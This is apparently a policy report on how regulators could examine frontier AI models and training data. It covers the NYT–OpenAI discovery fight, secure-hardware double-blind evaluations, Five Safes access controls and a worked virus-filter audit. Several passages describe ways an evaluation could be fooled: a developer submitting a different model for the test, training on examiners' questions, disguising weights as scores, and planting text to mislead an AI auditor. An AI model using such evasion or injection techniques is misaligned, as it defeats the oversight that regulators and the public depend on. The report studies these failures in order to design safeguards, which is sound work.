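Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, estimated that removing personal details from 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of their time, or three to four full working days. If the work grew in proportion, 120 million conversations would take 18 to 24 days, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily manage. But this was only one step, and the public copy of the publishers' motion leaves out his estimates of the computing costs, so outsiders can't tell whether the total was reasonable.

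OpenAI also raised the serious objection that the conversations belonged to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Two judges still ordered it to hand over the 20 million conversations with personal details removed. The version it produced in December 2025 had 19 billion redactions. The judge, who put that at over a thousand per conversation, called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January 2026, about a week before the period for gathering evidence ended.

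### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. Their main accusation is that OpenAI had been able to search its training data and its users' conversations all along.

The accusation rests largely on Project Giraffe, OpenAI's effort to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. Lieberman and colleagues say that, for this project, OpenAI built tools that searched training data for the publishers' articles. By June 2023 it had also collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them. The publishers say they learned the full story only on 8 April 2026, when Monaco testified under oath for the second time.

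The plaintiffs want the judge to treat it as proven that ChatGPT repeats their work on a substantial scale, and to tell the jury so. They also want her to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to make the company pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the closed room.

This is one side's account, and the most important parts of Monaco's testimony are missing from the public copy. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The motion says OpenAI replaced 10% of the conversations in the sample, or over two million, but it attributes about a million to deletions and 731,402 to a processing error, a total of about 1.7 million.

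OpenAI opposed the motion in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI called the disputed conduct routine and said the publishers had mischaracterised events. Earlier in the case, its lawyers had told the judge that the Giraffe analysis was meant to answer a question closely related to the publishers' but different from it.

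A tool that finds Times articles in some datasets can't necessarily find every publisher's articles in hundreds of terabytes, so OpenAI could have been telling the truth when it said it had no efficient way to search everything. But the judge was deciding who should do the searching, and she would surely have wanted to know that OpenAI had already done some of it.

The court has criticised OpenAI's conduct on narrower points. Law360's *In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* reports that in spring 2026 the judge found that Monaco had been unprepared for his first round of testimony and that OpenAI's lawyers had impeded it with repeated objections. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), she had ordered OpenAI in March to hand over 88 million records of ChatGPT's output, but put off deciding an earlier request for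 sanctions. Neither decision settles whether OpenAI lied about its tools.

The July motion appears to be undecided. OpenAI's page on the case lists court filings up to October 2026 but no ruling on the motion. The main dispute was also unresolved in early November, when the publishers were waiting to hear whether the judge would decide it without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

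### What the closed room couldn't provide

The training data seems to have stayed in the room. OpenAI's page criticises the Times repeatedly but doesn't accuse it of taking training data out. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI might not have noticed a leak or might not have wanted to publicise one.

Most of the publishers' trouble came from depending on OpenAI for software, computing power, safe storage for their work, and an honest description of what was there. The court order required a file listing the datasets with brief descriptions, but the publishers still spent months demanding the 78 million conversations without realising that they were already on the training-data machine. OpenAI said in May 2026 that they had been there since April 2025. The publishers suspect that OpenAI either hid the dataset or had lost track of it too.

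A regulator could ask for a better list before its inspectors arrive. The developer would have to name each dataset and the models trained on it, describe its own search tools, and disclose any relevant searches it had already run. A senior employee could sign the list, with a penalty for leaving something out. The regulator could also test the computer with a trial search before the time allotted for the examination begins.

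### A regulator is not a litigant

The publishers had to sue before they could demand anything, and then they could ask only for evidence relevant to their claims. That let them look for their own articles but not for instructions for making a virus. If the law gave it the power, a regulator checking a safety claim could search for those instructions without accusing the developer of anything.

Under American court rules, a litigant can request an inspection and ask the judge for sanctions if the other side obstructs it. The judge can award costs, exclude evidence or treat a disputed fact as established. But she can make the jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if she finds that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. The publishers filed their motion 21 months after the inspection began, which would be far too slow for a regulator with 90 days to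 decide whether a developer can release a model.

The European Commission wouldn't have to wait for a judge in the same way. EU rules already forbid developers from imposing technical constraints that seriously hinder access, and the Commission can itself fine a company. If a developer kept shutting down searches, the Commission could treat that as a separate breach, whatever the searches might have found.

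But the publishers could question an OpenAI employee under oath, a power that a regulator would also need. They say that is how they learned what Project Giraffe had done. Searching the training data alone might never have shown them which searches OpenAI had already run.

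## Can secure hardware protect model weights during an examination?

Secure hardware can hide a model's weights from a tester and the tester's questions from the developer. In 2026 Google and two outside testers did this with a small commercial model, and a Brussels think tank ran a much larger public model on similar hardware at a tolerable speed. But in these experiments no developer put secret weights on machines that someone else controlled, and a regulator can't use the hardware to check whether the developer supplied the right model.

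The publishers who searched OpenAI's training data had to work on a computer that OpenAI's engineers could change. An examiner who tests a model on the developer's computers has a similar problem, because the developer can read her questions and train its next model to do well on them. If she gets the weights and runs the test herself, the developer risks a leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", since each side needs something the other wants to keep secret.

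A trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware-protected part of a computer, is meant to solve this problem. Engineers often call a TEE an "enclave", but they don't mean a place where people work.

### How a chip vouches for its software

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a TEE keeps the computer's operator out. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to make a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
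2. When the TEE starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the TEE keeps in memory. An operator who copies the memory gets gibberish. The chip destroys the key when the TEE stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, from the startup code to the testing program, the system records its fingerprint. Engineers call this measurement.
4. The chip puts the fingerprints in a report and signs it. This signed report is the attestation. It also contains a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this TEE can read.
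5. The developer and the examiner each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect. If everything matches, they encrypt their secrets for the TEE and send them. Otherwise they send nothing.

Each side also supplies a random number for the chip to include in the report. Otherwise, the operator could change the software and then show them a report made before the change.

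The fingerprints form a chain:

new record = fingerprint(old record, next layer)

A change to one line of the startup code therefore changes every record after it.

The examiner also has to know which software a fingerprint belongs to. Trask and colleagues recommend building every layer above the chip maker's own code from public source code, in a way that lets anyone rebuild it and get an identical file. The examiner doesn't have to rebuild the software herself, because one honest outsider who gets a different fingerprint can expose a swap. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) adds public logs where anyone can look up what the builders have vouched for.

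Large AI models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which have their own memory, so these chips need protection too. Nvidia's H100 can produce its own attestation and exchange encrypted data with the main processor.

### An examination with two secrets

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 secret questions that test whether a model gives dangerous advice about chemicals. She and the developer agree on a program that loads the model, runs it on the questions, grades the answers and outputs how many are dangerous. The developer gives her a fake model that takes the same inputs as the real one, so she can write and test the program without the real weights.

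The developer or the regulator starts a TEE, and both check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the regulator sends the encrypted questions. Once both have approved the program, it runs, releases its result (37 dangerous answers, say) and shuts down. The developer learns that its model failed 37 questions but not which ones. The regulator learns the same number but never sees the weights. As in OpenSAFELY, the author of the code can't see the material it runs on.

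Whoever starts the TEE can also switch it off, but gets no other special power over it. A developer that expected a bad result could stop the test and blame a fault. The regulator could prevent this by starting the TEE herself, or the law could treat an unexplained shutdown as a breach.

Sometimes the program is secret as well. The developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the regulator's grading method may reveal what she suspects. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code. Software would check that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as addition and multiplication, that can't send data anywhere. However, hidden grading code could still disguise some of the weights as test scores, so the two sides also need to limit the size of the result.

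### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for managing this procedure, tried it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the program and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% reading and approving things. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but it protected nothing secret, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*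 acknowledges.

For *Attestable Audits*, Cambridge computer scientists built a prototype in Amazon's cloud and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. Amazon's TEEs couldn't use a GPU, so they compressed each weight to four bits and ran the model on ordinary processors. They compared this with the same compressed model outside a TEE and with a 16-bit version on an unprotected GPU.

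| | TEE | Ordinary processor, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The model ran only about 10% slower in the TEE than on the same number of processor cores without one, but the TEE needed a machine that cost twice as much to rent. Each token cost about 48 times as much in the TEE as on the GPU. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the cost on the ordinary processor without a TEE.) At these speeds, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take 15 hours in the TEE and about 8 minutes on the GPU. Nearly all of that difference in time comes from the lack of a GPU rather than from the encryption.

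Google's pilot, announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), did protect real secrets. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The questions came from MLCommons, a group that builds AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a secret test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and neither tester could see the weights.

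Google calls the model "frontier class", though it is the small, cheap member of the Gemini 2.5 family. It ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, that memory can hold at most 40 billion weights, one twenty-fifth as many as the hypothetical trillion-weight model used earlier.

The testers also had to trust Google a good deal. According to Trask and colleagues, AVERI couldn't inspect some of the code that ran the model, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have been too much work. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the TEE's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

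Google only had to trust its own cloud with its weights. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that a TEE can help keep test questions from a cooperative developer, but much weaker evidence on whether a developer could safely send its weights to a regulator's data center. The paper doesn't report any test scores, and its figure for the slowdown, under 5%, comes from Nvidia rather than from the pilot's own measurements.

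### Looking inside the model

These pilots only involved asking the models questions. An examiner looking for internal signs of lying needs the model's activations. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that a TEE disables debugging features, so she can't attach her usual tools from outside. The tools have to be part of the software that both sides check beforehand.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside examiners need this deeper access. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell worked, has since designed a system that provides some of it. The examiner can record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, and calculate gradients with respect to the input. She works through a fixed set of instruments inside the TEE and never gets the weights. The system also restricts and monitors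 what she takes out.

Pour Demain tested part of the design in 2026 on GLM-5.1, a public model with about 744 billion weights, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The instruments came from an open-source tool made by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the TEE slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use and 33% with the instruments attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the platform, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

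The explanation for the slowdown is convincing. The GPU runs at nearly full speed in a TEE, but encryption delays its messages to and from the main processor. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them with a single message. The instruments don't work during a replay, so the processor has to send the instructions one by one, and encryption delays each one.

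McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings in seconds, apparently for a different model. A task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 with the instruments attached and 2.168 with the TEE switched on as well. The instruments alone made the task take 3.5 times as long, and the TEE added another 38%. An examiner who accepts the delay from the instruments would probably accept the extra delay from the TEE.

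The prototype shows that an examiner can look inside a very large model within a TEE. It used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so it doesn't show that a developer would trust the system with a secret model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which describes a very similar design, says that the hardware is ready but that engineers still need to build and test the instruments.

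### Is it the right model?

A developer could upload a cautious version of its model for the test and sell customers a different one. The attestation would still be genuine, because the program did run on the file it received. To catch this, the regulator has to check that the weights she examined are the ones customers use.

In the *Attestable Audits* design, the TEE publishes the test result in a public log, along with fingerprints of the weights, the testing program and the questions. Customers later use the model through another TEE, which checks the weights against the log and stops if the fingerprints differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the tested model. Publishing the weights' fingerprint is safe because nobody can work out the weights from it.

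The developer would have to move its whole public service into TEEs to do this. There are cheaper links, but they are weaker.

| Link | What the developer does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | Publishes the fingerprint of each model it sells, signed by a senior employee | The employee could lie or make a mistake |
| Server inspection | Lets an inspector fingerprint the weights on servers she picks at random | Someone could swap the weights after she leaves |
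| Comparing answers | Lets the regulator ask the examined model and the public service the same questions | A very similar model might give the same answers |
| TEEs for customers | Runs the public service only on weights that match the log | It is expensive, and customers' software has to check the attestations |

Comparing answers could work quite well if the regulator bought them under another name. If the developer used a different model for one request in 100, a random sample of 300 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one answer from that model. The regulator would still have to recognise it, and even the same model can answer a question differently each time.

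Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the developer would need a new examination after every small update unless the regulator accepted some changes without one. Compressing a model, which developers do to make it cheaper to run, also changes the fingerprint. In *Attestable Audits*, a TEE can do the compression and sign a statement linking the fingerprints of the original and compressed models. This proves that one came from the other, but they may still behave differently. The regulator would also need fingerprints of the filters and standing instructions around the model, since changing those can change its answers.

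Attestation doesn't improve a test either. If the 1,000 questions are too easy, the model will pass. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI that assesses grant applications, but states that attestation doesn't prove that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct.

Training data is harder still, because the developer decides which folders to put in the TEE. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes using TEEs to issue certificates about confidential datasets and models. A certificate could state, for example, that a search of a particular dataset found no instructions for making a nerve agent, but it wouldn't cover data the developer left out. The publishers suing OpenAI didn't know about 78 million conversations on the machine they were searching, and an accurate certificate about the other folders wouldn't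 have revealed them. To prove that nothing is missing, a developer would probably have to train the model inside TEEs from the start and have them record every file they read, which can't be done for models that already exist.

### Who could cheat the hardware?

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that the biggest problem with TEEs is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Everyone has to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe and not to build in a backdoor. Trask and colleagues reply that the chip maker's lowest-level code is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't use it to target one of them. This is less reassuring if the manufacturer itself has a reason to cheat, such as an order from its government.

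*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same test on chips from several manufacturers. Faking the result on all of them would require a serious flaw in every brand. If three brands each had an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But a flaw in any one brand could leak the weights, and the chance of at least one flaw would rise from 1% with a single brand to about 3% with three. A developer would probably object to that added risk.

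In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggested a simpler approach. Regulating AI will need a new law anyway, and that law could require chip makers to show their designs to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. This wouldn't prove that a particular chip matched the design, but it would be much better than taking the manufacturer's word.

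Anyone with physical access to the machine is a more immediate worry. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that designers of newer TEEs gave up some protection against physical attacks for speed. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines. *Attestable Audits*, by contrast, says that encrypting the memory keeps physical attackers out. The survey's caution seems wiser here, because a leading model's weights are worth far more effort to steal than most secrets.

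The computer's location still matters, because a developer with physical access might be able to learn the questions or fake the result, and a regulator with physical access might be able to get the weights. Locks, cameras and a guard from each side would help, as would keeping the computer in a building that belongs to neither.

Ordinary software mistakes can also defeat a TEE. The security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in a TEE system that WhatsApp built for private AI features. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after it had taken the fingerprint, so an insider could have changed how the system behaved without changing the fingerprint that users checked. A regulator and a developer would also need an audit to find such faults before they used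 a TEE.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, takes a similar view in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). It says confidential computing isn't enough on its own to secure a whole system, and advises using it only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs.

### Would it be fast enough for the largest models?

Speed is now a fairly weak objection to secure hardware. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, reports that a protected GPU added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-weight model with long inputs. Even the 33% slowdown in Pour Demain's test would only lengthen a nine-day examination to twelve days.

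Model size is more of a problem. Eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and the hypothetical trillion-weight model needs 2 terabytes, so it would need at least two machines. Trask and colleagues say that the largest models will need clusters of TEEs connected by encrypted links, but they haven't built one for this purpose yet. The 2024 pilot team also warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal something about the model. Training a model inside a TEE would take even more memory, and none of these experiments included it.

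Developers have their own reasons to solve this. Irregular, a security company that worked with Anthropic on its design, notes that RAND strongly recommends this kind of hardware for models that need the two highest levels of protection against theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks it fourth in importance on its agenda for the field. If developers put their best models in TEEs to prevent theft, regulators could use the same machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

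### What if the examiner doesn't know what to look for?

A TEE suits a test that both sides can write down in advance. It suits an investigation less well, because the examiner decides what to try next after seeing each result. If each program took 28 minutes to approve, as in the 2024 pilot, and she wrote 40 short ones in a week, she and the developer's staff would spend over 18 hours on approvals. The developer would also see every program and could guess what she suspected.

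Pour Demain's approach reduces this problem by having the developer approve the instruments instead of each experiment. The examiner can then record activations for any questions she likes, within the limits on what information can leave. Blacked-out code with an approved list of functions gives her similar freedom. Both work best when she has some idea of where to look, and neither lets her read through the developer's files and notice something odd.

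*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests putting an open-source language model inside the TEE to act as the auditor. The model could read confidential files that the examiner isn't allowed to see and answer her questions about them. For example, she could ask whether the company's internal test reports match what it told the regulator, without agreeing on a new program for each question.

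Using an AI auditor is the most promising answer for open-ended work, but it brings back some old problems. The developer could plant text in the files to mislead the auditor, and the examiner couldn't check the auditor's reading against the originals. Someone would also have to check the auditor's answers for trade secrets before releasing them.

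## How would the Five Safes apply to an examination of weights and training data?

Secure hardware can hide a model's weights from an examiner, but people still have to decide what she may ask, where she may work next, and whether the developer can cut a paragraph from her report. The Five Safes cover most of those decisions. The controls on people and settings would need fairly small changes. The controls on projects and outputs would need a new decision-maker, because the owner or host of research data usually makes the final decision on both. The controls on data work well for training data but barely work for weights.

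### Why a leak would be worse

If someone copies 50 records out of an enclave that holds 500,000, about 50 people are harmed. The same share of the imaginary trillion-weight model is 200 megabytes of numbers that nobody can run. But a thief who copies the whole file has the whole model and can train away its safeguards, so the harm could reach people who have never dealt with the developer.

The developer can't get leaked weights back either. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and Hurel and colleagues report that the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who propose high-security rooms for AI audits, describe another leak. Mistral, a French developer, shared a model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024. Both developers had sent out copies, so neither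 leak shows how much a visitor could steal from a machine that someone else controls.

The threat of prison may deter an examiner from leaking the weights, but it can't undo a leak. The developer therefore needs controls that make the file physically hard to copy, which is easier because the file is so large.

### Projects: who chooses the question?

The Census Bureau approves research that benefits the Bureau, and British data owners can refuse any project. A regulator's access can't depend on the developer's benefit or consent, because the examination may lead to a fine or keep the model off the market. The regulator needs a legal power to demand access, like the European Commission's. The developer should be able to challenge the request before a judge but not veto it.

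The access decision should specify the claim the regulator is checking and what would show it to be false. Goyal and colleagues argue that rules for audits should also cover queries and computing power, since an auditor can sometimes make up for shallower access with more of these. Conversely, a regulator with "full access" to the weights but only 100 queries a day wouldn't learn much.

The three researchers who visited OpenAI in 2026 had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. That restriction would work poorly for a regulator, who may find something unexpected during the examination. Humpherson's suggestion of approving programmes instead of single projects would suit her better. An approval could cover one claim and any follow-up needed to check it. If the developer thought she had exceeded the approval, the regulator could continue while a judge decided, with the disputed results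 sealed until then.

### People: vetting, and the next job

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for protecting models from the most capable state hackers. The draft, written with input from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, has five levels of vetting. The top two levels include interviews with the person and their references. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights. According to the draft, private vetting may not be good enough without government help, which a regulator could get more easily than a company could.

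The harder problem is what an examiner remembers, because a training method she has learned could be very valuable to a rival.

Developers are already worried about this with embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks about having the company's staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. If its staff watched the evaluators, the company would learn what they suspect. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once is reasonable but weak, since an evaluator could finish at one on Friday and start at the next on Monday.

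A regulator could adopt the one-year ban that Uuk proposed for the EU's experts, and pay its examiners during the ban. This would be expensive, and some good people would still refuse the job. The regulator could reduce the number of people the ban affects by splitting the work, much as SAIL separates names from records. An examiner who searches the training data for virus research doesn't need to see the proportions in which the developer mixed it, and one who tests the model's abilities may not need to see the data at all.

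Confidentiality rules should also have an exception for serious danger. Tlaie and Farrell recommend training, contracts and penalties for examiners, but warn that these shouldn't weaken protections for whistleblowers.

### Settings: would a high-security room work?

Volkov and colleagues want auditors to work in a SCIF, the kind of room intelligence agencies use for secret documents. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings. The room has guards and shielding against sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search it for hidden devices. Inside, the auditor can study the model however she likes. Volkov and colleagues also suggest a less strict option, a laptop with no usable ports that can connect only to the company's research system. In both cases she works through a screen and a keyboard, which they call "human-bandwidth" access.

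This would protect weights well, but the proposal leaves a lot out. Volkov and colleagues believe the rooms would be cost-effective in AI hubs and universities, but haven't done the analysis. They don't know whether working in one would make an auditor 20% less productive or ten times less productive. They also say the rooms would need hardware that can run the largest models, or a link to it. Installing that hardware in a university would mean sending another copy of the weights there. It's safer to put only screens in the room, as the American research data centers do.

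A more basic objection is that the room only protects the developer from the examiner. Guards and shielding won't stop one of the developer's engineers from changing the computer at the other end of the cable.

Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on that computer. They would keep the weights on isolated machines inside a network with no outside connections, and physically limit how fast data can leave those machines. The limit has to be low, because at 1 megabyte a second the imaginary model's 2 terabytes could leave in 23 days, well within a 90-day examination. At 10 kilobytes a second, the transfer would take more than six years, and an examiner could still read text on a screen fairly easily.

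However, the draft would make it hard for an examiner to bring anything in. Developers would have to test and sign all code, including her tools, before it ran near the weights. They would also have to screen outside data for attacks on the model and have a person review it. Her questions might include attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, which the screening is meant to catch, and the reviewer would read questions she wanted to keep secret. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Before anyone builds the screening, a regulator should ask for a way to get an examiner's material through it, perhaps with a cleared reviewer who doesn't work for the developer.

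### Data: what can the developer hold back?

An agency can remove names from a census file and leave averages almost unchanged, but blurring a model's weights produces a different model. Even compressing Llama's weights lowered its score in the Cambridge test described earlier. If an examiner found a dangerous ability in a blurred model, the developer could blame the blurring, which might also hide dangerous abilities from her.

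The other four dimensions therefore have to adjust, as Green and Ritchie say they must whenever the level of detail is fixed.

Training data is easier to limit. The developer could mask private details, let the examiner search without browsing, or show her a random sample. But random samples often miss rare documents. Suppose 1,000 dangerous documents remain among 10 billion. A random sample of a million would probably contain none of them, and the examiner would need a sample of about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. She needs searches to find rare material, and samples to check how well the searches and filters work.

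### Outputs: who edits the report?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such evaluators. But anonymous sources told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Another source pointed out that information that a company considers a trade secret may also be evidence of risk.

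A regulator can't avoid that overlap, but it can take the decision away from the developer. The developer could mark passages that it thinks reveal protected information, and an independent reviewer with the right clearance could rule on each one.

The public should also know whether the redactions mattered. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report on the OpenAI visit, states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Readers have to take this on trust, but it is still far better than unexplained redactions.

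### The RUSI controls

In their report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues list controls they designed for outside testers who work under contract. Several of these controls would cause trouble in a regulator's examination.

| Risk | Some of the suggested controls | Problem for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | Nothing can leave the environment, and testers destroy their data afterwards | Findings have to leave, and evidence has to survive |
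| Learning how to rebuild it | The developer approves access and reviews patterns in the queries | The developer could block questions and learn what she suspects |
| Bypassing safeguards | Testers get a limited period of access | A developer could waste it on technical faults |
| Misusing dangerous abilities | Testers tell the developer about them within a set number of hours | The developer could change the model before she has preserved the evidence |
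| Stolen logins | Testers pass a security check before they get access | The developer could fail an unwelcome regulator |
| Access that lasts too long | Logins expire automatically | She might need to come back for an appeal |

Most of these problems have simple fixes, such as stopping the clock during a fault or having another public body do the security check. A bigger difficulty is that Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control. Their list also has no separate entry for tampering with the model, although they consider changing its internals the most dangerous kind of access.

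### Who should host the examination?

| Host | Who holds a copy of the weights | Who controls the machine | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Regulator | The developer and the regulator | The regulator | Both |
| Third party | The developer, and the third party in encrypted form | The third party | The developer, or a regulator and a court with part of the key each |

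If the developer hosts the examination, nobody makes another copy of the weights and training data, but the developer could watch the examiner, interfere with her work or cut off her access. If the regulator hosts it, the examiner controls her own work, but thieves have another copy to target, and every other country whose regulator does the same adds one more.

A third party could hold an encrypted copy that it can't read. The law could require the developer to split the key between the regulator and a court, so that the developer can't block an examination by withholding it. Suppose the key is the digit 7. The developer picks a random digit, say 4, for the court and gives the regulator 3, because the two add up to 7. (If a total is above 9, only its last digit is used.) The regulator can't work out the key from the 3 alone, because the court's part could be any digit. A real key is much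 longer, but the same method works on each digit.

Once the two parts of the key are combined, the third party would need a trusted execution environment to avoid seeing the decrypted weights. The developer would also have to trust that hardware, and trust the regulator and the court not to collude to misuse the key.

The developer should probably host most examinations, on machines that the regulator has inspected and that the developer's engineers can't change without her. A third party makes more sense as host if the developer has already tampered with a test or might delete the model. The regulator should probably host only if no independent third party exists.

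The host's own security also needs checking. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, outline a system in which the US government would inspect developers in person, try to break into their systems and suspend those that violate the rules. Of their four options, they expect this one to give the best security and burden the industry most. The inspections would test how well a developer guards its model, not how the model behaves. A regulator or third party that held weights should face the same tests.

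Tlaie and Farrell prefer examinations on the developer's premises, but in 2025 they called these unfeasible for now because governments may see foreign inspectors as spies. That concern could easily stop the European Commission from visiting an American company, though it shouldn't stop a regulator from visiting a company in its own country.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that it removed instructions for growing dangerous viruses from its training data, and that its new model can't help anyone grow one. A regulator has 90 days to check both claims. (The numbers below are invented.)

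On the first day she issues an access decision covering the training data, the filtering records, the weights, 80 AI chips and interviews with staff. The examination could stall if the developer argues in court that training data isn't part of the model, as a developer could under the EU's rules. The law would need to settle that question in advance or pause the deadline while the court decides.

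Before the inspectors ask anything, a program calculates a fingerprint, which is a short number, for every weights file and training file. It then calculates one fingerprint for the whole list, which the regulator publishes. If anyone later changes or removes a file, the list's recalculated fingerprint will no longer match the published one.

The developer also signs an inventory of its datasets, and the inspectors check it against the training logs. If the logs record 20 trillion training tokens and the listed datasets account for only 18 trillion, the inspectors ask about the other 2 trillion. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a dataset that the developer used twice. The examination is most likely to fail unnoticed at this step, because a developer could leave the same dataset out of both the inventory and the logs.

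Next, the inspectors search for known instructions, then use a small AI model to look for paraphrases. A model with 100 million weights does about two calculations per weight for each token:

2 × 100,000,000 × 20,000,000,000,000 = 4 × 10²¹

A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 116 days for the search. With 80 chips it would take a day and a half, so the decision had to mention the chips.

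To test the search, the regulator secretly adds 100 harmless documents written in the style of the dangerous ones. If the program finds 85 of them, it probably misses about 15% of the dangerous ones, assuming both kinds are equally hard to find.

The inspectors also check the developer's filter. It gave each document a danger score from 0 to 1 and removed everything above 0.8. Five million documents scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Virologists read a random sample of 3,000 of these and find six with dangerous instructions:

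6 ÷ 3,000 × 5,000,000 = 10,000

About 10,000 dangerous documents probably remain in that range. The sample contained only six, so the true number could easily be between 4,000 and 22,000. The first claim is therefore false. At two minutes a document, the reading takes 100 hours, and the regulator could lose weeks if she hasn't already cleared some virologists.

The second claim is harder to check. The model answers only 10% of questions about related but harmless laboratory work, even with its filters off. The inspectors then train a copy on 200 solved examples, and its score rises to 60%. They do the same with a comparison model that was never trained on virus research, and its score rises from 10% to 20%. This suggests that the first model had already learned much of the material and the extra training brought it out. The evidence is strong only if the two models learn other subjects equally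 well, and the regulator may struggle to find a suitable comparison model.

If neither model had improved, the inspectors could say only that their methods hadn't brought out the ability, not that the model lacked it.

They also need to check that customers use the same model, ideally by comparing fingerprints on the company's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions newer techniques that may detect major changes to a model just by querying it, but says researchers don't yet understand the techniques' limits well.

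Finally, the inspectors interview the engineers who built the filter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR considers staff interviews necessary to investigate why a model misbehaved, and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. The regulator may have time to show that both claims it is examining are wrong, but not to find out why.

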